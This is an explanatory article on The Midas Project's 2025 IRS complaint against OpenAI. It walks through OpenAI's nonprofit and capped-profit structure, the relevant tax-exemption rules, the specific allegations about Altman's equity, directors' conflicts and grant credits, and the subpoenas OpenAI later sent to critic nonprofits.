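# The Midas Project's 2025 IRS complaint against OpenAI

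## OpenAI's charity, its tax exemption and the campaign before July 2025

On 10 July 2025 The Midas Project, a very small American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It asked the IRS to investigate whether OpenAI had broken the rules for tax-exempt charities, which apply to the charity at the top of its corporate structure. HODL FM reported that the group publicly warned that OpenAI would endanger its founding mission if it weakened its nonprofit protections.

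### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, did not want a profit-seeking company to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founding certificate irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to charitable purposes and barred any of its income or assets from benefiting any director, officer or other private person. These terms appear in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), filed by a coalition of charities and labour groups opposed to OpenAI's later plans. Backers promised $1 billion at the launch. Donors actually gave $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private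 Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff.

Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI wanted. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI gave the example of its language model GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. So in 2019 the nonprofit's board created a commercial subsidiary that could raise money from investors and offer employees a financial stake.

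The subsidiary capped investors' profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, OpenAI expected lower multiples for later rounds, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The nonprofit also moved assets into the subsidiary. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit received fair value for them, in the form of its own capped stake, based on an independent valuation that the board had commissioned.

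How good this bargain was for the charity depends on how much money one expects OpenAI to make. The coalition behind the petition called the cap "preposterously high". Relying on press reports, and conceding that the terms were not entirely public, it said Microsoft would get 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49 percent, with 2 percent for the nonprofit, until Microsoft reached a ceiling of about $92 billion. On those figures the nonprofit would receive very little for years, and its claim would be worth little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company. But OpenAI had said in 2019 that success would bring in orders of magnitude more than it owed investors and staff, and in that case nearly all the value would be above the caps and go to the nonprofit.

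In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and run the whole business. The nonprofit would exchange its existing stake for shares, at a price set by independent financial advisers, and take up charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors were pressing for the conversion. Under the terms of a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, their money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to finish converting by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

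On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up part of the plan. The nonprofit would keep control. It alone would appoint the PBC's directors, it could remove them at any time for any reason, and it would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. The plan still included the PBC and ordinary shares. Ordinary shares have no cap on returns, so the nonprofit would own part of the company, where previously it had been entitled to all returns above the caps. The directors' duties would also change. OpenAI had warned investors in the capped-profit company that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a PBC have to weigh the two. The nonprofit's power to choose the directors did not settle what they would owe to the mission, and much of the argument after May was about this.

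### What the exemption gives and demands

The nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts charities. Such organisations generally pay no federal income tax on money from their charitable work, and their donors can usually deduct gifts from their taxable income. In return, they must be "organized and operated exclusively" for charitable or similar purposes. To be "organized" for such purposes, a charity must have founding documents that permanently dedicate its assets to them, even if it closes. To be "operated" for them, it must engage primarily in activities that further its purpose, and its earnings must not flow to insiders.

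"Exclusively" is less strict than it sounds, since courts tolerate minor non-charitable activities. But the Supreme Court held in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) that a single substantial non-charitable purpose destroys the exemption, however many charitable purposes an organization also has. Owning a profitable business is not in itself such a purpose. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told Fortune (2024) that profit and mission need not conflict, and that even a conflict need not be a problem so long as the nonprofit's goal takes precedence. He thought this was probably one reason why nobody had heard of the IRS or an attorney general challenging OpenAI. A critic therefore needs a more specific rule than one against investors getting very rich. Three such rules matter here, and a hypothetical food bank can illustrate them.

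*Private inurement* is the prohibited transfer of a charity's income or assets to insiders such as directors and officers. An example would be a food bank's treasurer pocketing a tenth of every donation. The statute says that "no part" of the net earnings may go to insiders, so even a small sum breaks the rule. The food bank may still pay its treasurer a reasonable salary for real work.

*Private benefit* is a more than incidental advantage that a charity gives to any private party, insider or not. Suppose the food bank agrees to hand out only one supermarket chain's products, along with vouchers for the chain's shops. Nobody from the chain sits on the board, so this is not inurement. The food bank may still lose its exemption if the chain's gain is large compared with the good done for hungry people. If the chain only earns some goodwill by donating bread, the benefit is incidental and lawful.

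An *excess benefit transaction* is a deal in which a charity gives an insider more than it receives in return. Suppose a food bank buys a van worth $15,000 from one of its directors for $40,000. The director must return the $25,000 excess and owes a penalty tax of 25 percent of it, or $6,250. If the director doesn't put things right in time, there is a further tax of 200 percent of the excess, or $50,000. Board members who knowingly approved the purchase can owe tax as well. A charity can lose its exemption over inurement or private benefit, a drastic remedy that can hurt the people it serves. The excess benefit rules allow the IRS to tax the individuals involved without revoking the charity's exemption.

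### Who enforces what

The IRS administers these federal rules and can audit a charity, impose penalty taxes and revoke an exemption. It has no general power to approve or block a charity's reorganisation, and it does not supervise charitable assets on behalf of the public the way a state does.

State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, state law gives the attorney general primary responsibility for this. The attorney general can investigate, require testimony under oath and go to court, if necessary to dissolve a nonprofit that has abandoned its purpose. Delaware's attorney general also has a role, because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation and its directors owe their duties under Delaware law. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 by agreement with both offices, as The Fletcher School recounts.

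California also had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit health insurer, which moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993. Under pressure from the state, it agreed to endow two new foundations with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. The case, which OpenAI's critics cited repeatedly, helps explain why they wrote to attorneys general first.

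### The Midas Project

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two nonprofits that campaign to change how food companies treat animals or to replace animal products. In the project's launch post, he argued that AI risk was partly a market failure, because consumers wanted the industry to slow down but could not express this through what they bought. He preferred regulation but thought it was coming too slowly. Animal welfare groups had pushed nearly all large US food companies to promise to use cage-free eggs by threatening to embarrass the companies that held out, one at a time, and Johnston proposed using the same method on AI companies. At the time, he was also on the board of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems.

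The Midas Project's first target was Cognition, a startup with an autonomous coding agent and no published safety policy. A commenter objected that Cognition did not train large models of its own and so was not the main danger. Johnston largely agreed, but replied that a new group had to start with a company too small to ignore it. In a funding appeal towards the end of 2024, he reported that Cognition had released an acceptable use policy, and admitted that the group had no strong record of changing how companies behave. It had spent less than $25,000 since that summer, he was its only full-time employee, and it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. It had also just become a 501(c)(3) organisation, subject to the same rules it would soon accuse OpenAI of breaking.

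The Midas Project describes itself as a watchdog that works to ensure AI benefits everybody, not just the companies developing it. It says it supports technology and that most people who take part in its campaigns are volunteers. In its first year, it helped lead a petition over what Johnston called the slow abandonment of OpenAI's safety and nonprofit mission.

### The campaign, January 2024 to June 2025

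In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after Microsoft offered to hire him and OpenAI's staff, and most employees threatened to leave. Several of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, the group's president, Weissman, asked Bonta to investigate whether the for-profit now effectively controlled the nonprofit and, if so, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution and move its assets to another charity. He acknowledged that the board's motives remained unclear, and his evidence was circumstantial. His argument about price has held up better. He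 argued that valuing the nonprofit's percentage stake would produce too low a figure, because the nonprofit also held complete control of the company and the right to all profits above the caps. In a later letter to the attorneys general of both states, *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit*, Public Citizen asked that any payment for the conversion go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI, because it considered the existing nonprofit too compromised to receive the money.

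The opposition widened as the conversion drew nearer. Meta, a direct competitor, wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its plan. It argued, in The Markup's (2025) summary, that if OpenAI succeeded, startups could enjoy nonprofit status until they began to make money. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) followed on 29 January 2025, with 27 signatories from California foundations and nonprofits. They asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's past conduct and its plans, and to block the restructuring until there was an independent valuation of the charitable assets and governance free of profit motives. Two of the signatories, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, were created through health insurance conversions in the 1990s.

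The coalition, which had grown to about 60 members, then submitted its formal petition on 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) noted that a petition, unlike a letter, would oblige Bonta to respond. The petitioners wanted a lawsuit, a full accounting of the assets and their transfer to one or more independent nonprofits. They also argued that OpenAI was violating its federal tax exemption, although Bonta does not administer it.

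Eight days later, the open letter Not for Private Gain asked Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to keep the existing nonprofit in charge, which was close to the opposite of what the earlier critics had requested. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and ten former OpenAI employees. It argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that AGI goes well and no sum of money would buy back that much influence over a leading developer. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. It also asked the attorneys general to preserve the profit caps and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision.

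This disagreement explains why OpenAI's concession of 5 May satisfied one camp more than the other. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation repeated, in a statement reproduced in the foundation's *News Round-Up*, that the assets belonged in an independent public trust. The other group's May update, also titled Not for Private Gain (2025), conceded that the new plan might be a step in the right direction and asked for details.

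The Midas Project's main contribution was *The OpenAI Files*, an interactive website it published on 18 June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, another technology watchdog. Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and had spent a month turning it into a report of more than 50 pages, according to *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The two groups compiled over 200 sources, including press reports, company documents and the accounts of dozens of former employees, under four headings: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The report's reliability therefore depends on those sources, and a reader who had followed OpenAI closely would have recognised much of it.

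Its findings on the restructuring are not equally well supported. The claim that investors had forced the change is well supported, because OpenAI had told Bonta a month earlier that its recent investments were conditional on near-term changes to its structure. The claim that the profit caps would go follows from the move to ordinary shares. The claim that the nonprofit might lose power in practice while keeping formal control was a prediction about how directors would behave under Delaware law, and OpenAI disputed it. Elsewhere, the two groups documented exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. They also quoted former leaders such as Mira Murati, once chief technical officer, who had not felt "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

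In The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the groups called for OpenAI to keep the caps, put the mission first and accept stronger oversight. Johnston added that OpenAI's structure created "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That overstates the law, because the duty is owed to the public as a whole and the power to enforce it lies mainly with the attorneys general.

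Much of this material was of no use to a tax authority, because the tax code does not forbid rushed safety testing or harsh exit agreements, even if they are serious failings. But the passages on uncapped returns and on directors with possible financial interests in the restructuring could be restated as claims about private benefit and insiders' gains. Three weeks later, The Midas Project raised those themes with the IRS.

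## What the complaint alleged and how it fares under tax law

The Midas Project announced its complaint in a thread on X. *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (2025), an article on the cryptocurrency news site The Shib Daily, quotes the thread at length. The group said it had documented "abandoned safeguards, rife conflicts of interest", a financial upside for Sam Altman and possible misuse of charitable funds. This section covers the allegations in the thread and in press reports, and the filing itself may contain fuller arguments for some of them.

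### When a conflict of interest breaks the rules

Several of the allegations describe conflicts of interest, in which a director has a personal stake in a charity's decision. The tax code doesn't forbid this, so a local builder can sit on the board of a food bank and also repair its roof. The IRS encourages charities to adopt a conflict policy, but the law doesn't require one. The IRS looks for an improper benefit, such as a repair bill well above the going rate.

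Treasury regulations also give charities a way to protect a deal with an insider. The IRS must presume that the price was fair if directors with no stake in the deal approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. To overcome the presumption, the IRS needs evidence that undermines the data. Skipping these steps doesn't break the law, but the charity would then have to defend the price on the facts, without the presumption.

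A complaint about conflicts therefore has to identify a transaction and give some reason to think it was bad for the charity. A director's other business interests are a reason to investigate, but not much more.

### Altman's possible equity and his investments

Altman was chief executive of the for-profit and a director of the nonprofit that controlled it. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman's Alleged Tax Law Violations*, reported the group's argument that this put him on both sides of negotiations that could enrich him. Investors valued OpenAI at about $300 billion, so a one percent stake in the restructured company would have been worth about $3 billion.

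OpenAI replied that Altman had no direct equity in the company and declined to comment further. It had previously said it had made no decision about equity for its leaders. Nine months later, Business Today (2026) also reported that he held no direct equity and that his 2024 salary was $66,000.

This reply does not address the claim that Altman stood to gain. But under the excess benefit rules, the IRS taxes benefits that insiders have already received, and in July 2025 Altman had received no shares. This part of the complaint was a warning about a future deal, and the IRS did not yet have a benefit to value.

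Even if OpenAI had given Altman shares, it would have had a decent defence. A charity may show that an insider's compensation is reasonable by comparing it with pay at similar for-profit companies. Founders who run companies of OpenAI's size often hold stakes worth billions, and $66,000 is a very low salary for the job. A critic could answer that OpenAI had kept Altman for years without giving him equity, so it evidently didn't need to pay him billions to stay. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he was doing the job "because I love it".

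The excess benefit rules also might not apply because the shares would come from the for-profit, not the charity. The rules cover benefits that a charity provides directly or through a company it controls, but the regulations define control of a corporation as owning more than half of its stock, by vote or by value. Under the May 2025 plan, the nonprofit would appoint all of the PBC's directors but might own far less than half of the company. The IRS and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the power to appoint directors would count as a majority "by vote."

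The other part of the allegation concerned Altman's personal investments in companies that dealt with OpenAI. The thread named the nuclear fusion company Helion, the biotechnology startup Retro Biosciences and the payments company Stripe, and claimed he could gain hundreds of millions of dollars. Singh adds the social network Reddit and the chipmaker Rain AI.

*The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, a 2024 news investigation reposted on nhac.vn, gives some figures for these investments. Altman put $375 million into Helion in 2021, his largest startup investment at the time. He recused himself when OpenAI and Helion began to discuss a deal, as a conflict policy should require of a director. The talks had not yet produced any gain.

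Altman had already gained from OpenAI's deal with Reddit. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay Reddit to use its content in ChatGPT and other products. Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6 percent of Reddit, whose share price rose 10 percent after the announcement. The rise added $69 million to the value of his stake, bringing it to $754 million. OpenAI said Altman had not led the negotiations.

Whether Altman received an improper benefit under tax law depends on whether OpenAI overpaid Reddit, not on the $69 million, which came from investors' reaction to the deal. If OpenAI had paid Reddit $50 million more than the content was worth, Altman's share of the excess would have been about $3.8 million. Press accounts of the complaint give no evidence of overpayment. Altman's stake also doesn't make Reddit an insider, because the rules treat a company that way only if insiders hold more than 35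 percent of its voting power.

Still, investments like these make it hard for outsiders to tell whose interests a deal serves. The April 2025 petition led by the San Francisco Foundation cited another example, OpenAI's venture capital fund, which Altman personally owned until he gave up control in March 2024. His formal ownership suggests that OpenAI had been careless about separating his affairs from its own, though it doesn't prove that he profited from the fund. The House Oversight Committee (2026) later began an inquiry into conflicts of this general kind.

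### The other directors

According to Singh, the complaint also named three other members of the board. Bret Taylor, its chair, had co-founded Sierra, a startup that resells OpenAI's models to businesses and was worth $4.5 billion according to the thread. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer site that was an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi led Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm whose data centres stood to gain from demand for AI.

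In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI listed all three among the board's independent directors. It also said it had adopted a stronger conflict policy and a whistleblower hotline after the events of November 2023. Someone can be independent of OpenAI's management and still have a commercial interest in what OpenAI does, so the group and OpenAI may partly have been using "independent" differently.

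These ties are weak evidence of improper benefits. Sierra and Quora were customers that paid OpenAI, so the IRS would have to find that OpenAI gave them better terms than it gave similar customers. Ogunlesi's interest was less direct. His firm's data centres would gain from an AI boom whichever company led it, and the reports mention no contract between the firm and OpenAI.

The ties matter more for the presumption of fairness, which would have covered a grant of shares to Altman only if the directors approving it had no conflicts. The regulations exclude a director who approves a benefit for an insider when that insider has approved, or will approve, a benefit for the director. So if Altman had approved favourable terms for Sierra, Taylor might not have counted as disinterested when voting on Altman's shares. OpenAI could probably have avoided this problem by giving the vote to a committee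 drawn from the five other independent directors its letter lists, whom the reports of the complaint don't name.

### Grants and API credits

The complaint claimed that OpenAI might be using charitable grants to find customers for its business. In the thread, the group wrote that the nonprofit often makes grants as API credits, which "effectively subsidize demand for the for-profit and create captive customers". API credits are prepaid access to OpenAI's models for people who build software or run research on them. A laboratory that designs its work around free credits may well become a paying customer when they run out.

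The rule against private benefit covers this kind of arrangement. The petition had cited *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), a US Tax Court case about a nonprofit that ran self-improvement seminars under licence from for-profit companies. The court found that the nonprofit "was simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" and did not qualify for tax exemption.

Whether OpenAI's credits resemble this depends on who paid for them. If the nonprofit bought credits from the for-profit company at full price with its own funds and gave them away, charitable money went to the company. If the company donated the credits, the nonprofit lost nothing, although the company may still have gained customers.

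According to Singh, the complaint objected that NextGenAI, a $50 million programme, required universities and hospitals to use OpenAI's tools. OpenAI launched the programme in March 2025 with 15 research institutions, including Caltech and the California State University system, and offered them research grants, funding for computing and API access. Its letter says that "OpenAI" committed the money but does not specify which entity.

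The nonprofit's tax returns make it unlikely that it paid for NextGenAI. Its gross receipts were $5,363,248 in 2023 and $691,271 in 2024, according to its Forms 990. ProPublica's data from these returns show that it spent $7.78 million in 2024 and had total assets of $14.7 million. The returns cover the years before NextGenAI, so they can't rule out a large transfer to the nonprofit in 2025. But a charity with $14.7 million in assets could not have funded a $50 million programme by itself. The for-profit most likely paid for most or all of it, which would make the programme ordinary corporate giving with a commercial motive, and that is legal. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion, since its letter mentioned NextGenAI in a passage about expanding its nonprofit work.

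That leaves the nonprofit's own grants. The private benefit test doesn't depend on the size of the company, so The Midas Project would have a serious point if most of these grants were credits that the nonprofit had bought from its own subsidiary, even though helping researchers use AI can be a charitable activity. This is true even though spending the whole $7.78 million on credits would have added only about 0.2 percent to the company's 2024 revenue, which was $3.7 billion by the petition's figures. To establish its point, The Midas Project would need a breakdown of the grants into cash and credits, and the price the nonprofit paid for the credits.

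### Safeguards that OpenAI had described to the IRS

The complaint also alleged that OpenAI was about to abandon safeguards it had promised the IRS. The Shib Daily's description is slightly garbled, but the safeguards seem to have been that the nonprofit would keep managerial control, that the mission would come before profit, and that OpenAI would keep conflicts of interest from unduly benefiting the for-profit.

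OpenAI probably did not make these promises when it first applied for its exemption. It applied on 1 September 2016 and received the exemption on 3 November, according to OpenAI's (2017) California registration form. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI told the IRS it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". OpenAI therefore had no reason to explain how it would supervise a commercial business.

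A more plausible place is the annual Form 990. A charity in a joint venture with a taxable entity must state on the form whether it has taken steps to safeguard its exempt status, and the three safeguards would fit there. OpenAI's description of itself also changed slowly on these forms. The mission statement in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the year after it created the capped-profit company, still described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

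Charities may change the plans they described to the IRS, but they can rely on their exemption letters only while their purposes and methods remain consistent with the exemption. After a significant change, the IRS can reexamine the facts. The legal question is then whether OpenAI still met the conditions for exemption without the old safeguards.

Courts have treated control as essential when a charity goes into business with private investors. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), also cited in the petition, the Tax Court held that a charity's property may be serving a private use when private interests control it and gain more than incidental benefits. OpenAI was in a much better position under this standard after 5 May 2025, when it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

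Putting the mission before profit is harder for OpenAI. Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor who has studied OpenAI, argued in Fortune (2024), as Darryll Jones has, that the charitable purpose must win when the two sides of such a venture conflict. But directors of a PBC only have to balance the mission against other interests. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners pointed out that under Delaware law these directors owe no duty to the public, and only substantial shareholders can sue over the balance.

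OpenAI could answer that the nonprofit would be a substantial shareholder and could dismiss directors who neglected the mission. That answer is reasonable if the nonprofit's board is willing to dismiss them. The complaint's allegations about safeguards and conflicts support each other on this point, because the nonprofit's control protects the mission only if the people exercising it aren't compromised by conflicts of interest.

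### The petition's tax argument and OpenAI's answer

In a letter dated 15 May 2025, eight weeks before The Midas Project filed its IRS complaint, OpenAI responded to a tax argument in the petition of 9 April. The letter therefore contains OpenAI's general position on the exemption, but no reply on API credits or the three directors' companies.

The petitioners argued that OpenAI's investors had become the real beneficiaries of a charity. They pointed to Microsoft's large share of future profits, the nonprofit's small share, and OpenAI's use of tax-deductible donations and its exemption to get ahead of competitors that had neither. They called all of this private inurement, a label that fits poorly because inurement concerns insiders and most investors were not insiders. *Harding Hospital v. United States* (1974), which they cited, involved doctors who had gained control over a nonprofit hospital's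 patients and the income from them. Private benefit would have been the better claim, but it requires showing that investors received more than the charity needed to give them to raise the money, and the petitioners made little attempt to show this. They also said that the structure shielded investors from risk, which is hard to reconcile with their observation that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, since investors' money was funding the losses.

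The petitioners also conceded that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because it left the nonprofit's board in control, and quoted three nonprofit-law scholars, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Horwitz, who had called it "painstakingly structured" to protect the exemption. They said things went wrong in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman but could not keep him out. If so, the legal dispute is about whether the board's control was real, which a tax auditor would find much harder to judge than a contract price.

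In its letter, OpenAI denied that the nonprofit had broken any condition of its exemption. It argued that the private benefits its work creates for employees and investors did not mean that charitable assets were going to private use. It said that it needed to offer employees a stake to hire them, and that Microsoft had negotiated at arm's length. It compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, the charity that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

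The comparison with Mozilla supports OpenAI's case only in showing that a charity can own a profitable technology company. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary, so no outside shareholders share in the profits. Google and Yahoo, which OpenAI's letter mentions, were commercial partners. Mozilla has no equivalent to the uncapped returns that OpenAI was proposing to give outside investors.

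In a footnote to the same letter, OpenAI quoted the California Department of Justice's view that questions about the federal exemption were to "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service". The department had recently rejected a request from Elon Musk to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. Both points help explain why someone might take these arguments to the IRS.

### Penalty taxes and revocation

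If the IRS did find an improper deal, the most likely penalties would be taxes on individuals under section 4958 of the tax code. For example, if a hypothetical charity gave its director shares worth $150 million for work worth $50 million, the excess benefit would be $100 million, and he would owe a 25 percent tax of $25 million. If he didn't return the $100 million with interest in time, he would also owe a 200 percent tax of $200 million, for a total of $225 million. Board members who knowingly approved the deal would owe 10 percent of the excess, but the law caps that tax at $20,000 per deal for all of them together.

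Section 4958 applies to public charities. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face stricter rules that ban most deals with insiders even at a fair price. OpenAI's nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, though some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation.

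Revoking the exemption would have made little difference to the nonprofit at first. Even if all its 2024 revenue had been taxable, it would have owed only about $145,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate. The larger cost would have come later, if the nonprofit sold shares in OpenAI at a large gain and had to pay tax on money meant for charity. The director in the example would keep his shares unless the IRS also used section 4958 against him. Revocation therefore suits a charity that has stopped being charitable better than one whose directors have made a bad deal. Before revoking an exemption over an excess benefit, the IRS must consider how large the benefit was compared with the charity's genuine work, and whether the charity has recovered the money and acted to prevent a repeat.

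## OpenAI's questions about the group's motives and funding

OpenAI's reported reply to the complaint was about Altman's equity. Singh, writing three days after the filing, does not mention the company asking who funded The Midas Project. OpenAI's lawyers raised that question in August, when they demanded the group's donor records for use in a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk.

### The open letter of 4 August

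By then OpenAI had another reason to notice The Midas Project. According to *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, the group launched an open letter on 4 August 2025 with Encode, a three-person AI policy nonprofit, and EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the April petition to California's attorney general. The letter, quoted in Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*, asked for "at least a basic level of transparency" about how the restructuring would affect OpenAI's legal commitments to the public.

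The organisers asked OpenAI seven questions. They asked whether it would still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission before profit, whether the nonprofit would keep full management control, which of the nonprofit's directors would receive equity, and whether the profit caps would stay. They also asked whether OpenAI planned to commercialise AGI, and whether it stood by its charter, in which it had pledged to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. Finally, they asked it to publish the for-profit's operating agreement and its estimates of what the profits above the caps might be worth. This last request mattered most for the argument about price, because outsiders knew the profit-sharing terms mainly from press reports.

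Encode listed Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry among the letter's first signatories, along with dozens of nonprofits, more than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, also signed. The letter eventually drew more than 10,000 signatures, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

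### The subpoenas

On the evening of 19 August, 40 days after the IRS complaint and 15 days after the letter, Johnston's roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was knocking on their door with legal documents. Johnston was travelling in California, so he received the papers by email. They were two 15-page subpoenas, one for The Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. In a later interview, quoted by Landymore in Futurism, he said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address.

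Some of OpenAI's demands concerned Musk and Meta, but others were much broader. OpenAI wanted to know every source of the group's funding, with the amount and date of each contribution. It also wanted all of the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, any possible change to them, and any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. The group had spent a year collecting information about OpenAI, so this request covered a large part of its files. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the organisers of the open letter held private information about people who had signed it. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring.

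OpenAI sent similar demands to other critics. In October, NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that at least seven nonprofits had received them, including The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

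### How a lawsuit reaches outsiders

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Each side can also use a subpoena to demand evidence from people who are not part of the case. In federal court, where Musk was suing OpenAI, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the lawyer must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly.

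The recipient can hand over the documents, object in writing or ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. An objection suspends the duty to produce the disputed documents until the other side persuades a judge to order it. Courts can punish someone who ignores a valid subpoena, but not someone who objects properly and waits. So a small nonprofit that can find and pay for a lawyer can often avoid the most burdensome parts of an excessive demand.

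Delivering a subpoena to the recipient's home is also normal. A sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had called ahead. The visits were understandably alarming, but the contents of the subpoenas are better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to do.

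### Why OpenAI suspected Musk

OpenAI had good reasons to worry about Musk. He had helped found it, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, dropped that case in June and brought a new one in federal court in August. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

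On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk. It called the bid a sham, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* describes his lawsuit as part of "a broader strategy of harassment" meant to slow OpenAI down and help xAI. According to MLex's *Musk files reply for dismissal of OpenAI's US counterclaims over for-profit status* (2025), the counterclaims alleged unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business and relied on Musk's letters to regulators, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's lawyers called the counterclaims a public relations exercise.

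These counterclaims gave OpenAI its legal grounds for approaching the nonprofits, which were lobbying the same two attorneys general about the same restructuring. If Musk had secretly paid for some of that lobbying, it would have been evidence of the harassment OpenAI alleged, and OpenAI would have been entitled to look for it. OpenAI also had some reason to suspect that its competitors were cooperating. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, into his bid, and Meta's letter to Bonta in December 2024 had endorsed Musk as a representative of the public interest.

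Kwon made the company's case publicly in October, after Calvin described his subpoena on X. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with him. He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", as quoted in Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). In September, The Decoder had relayed a complaint from Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, that critics were dodging the question of who funded them.

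Kwon was more pointed about Johnston's group. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". He said this raised questions about their funding and coordination. He also defended the breadth of the requests, saying that lawyers ask for "all" documents as standard language and then negotiate over what the recipient will produce, which is often how American litigation works.

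### The objection to breadth

Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk with "man I wish". He objected to everything else OpenAI had asked for, and pointed out that neither he nor his group had taken part in Musk's case.

The most useful legal criticism came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI. He had collaborated on the Not for Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very hostile to the company, quotes his posts at length. Page accepted that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to relevant information about harassment by Musk, so long as its requests were well founded and narrowly tailored, but he argued that nobody has a general right to learn who funds their critics. He noted that Encode's brief had disclosed its funding, and that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe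 Science and Technology had filed no briefs.

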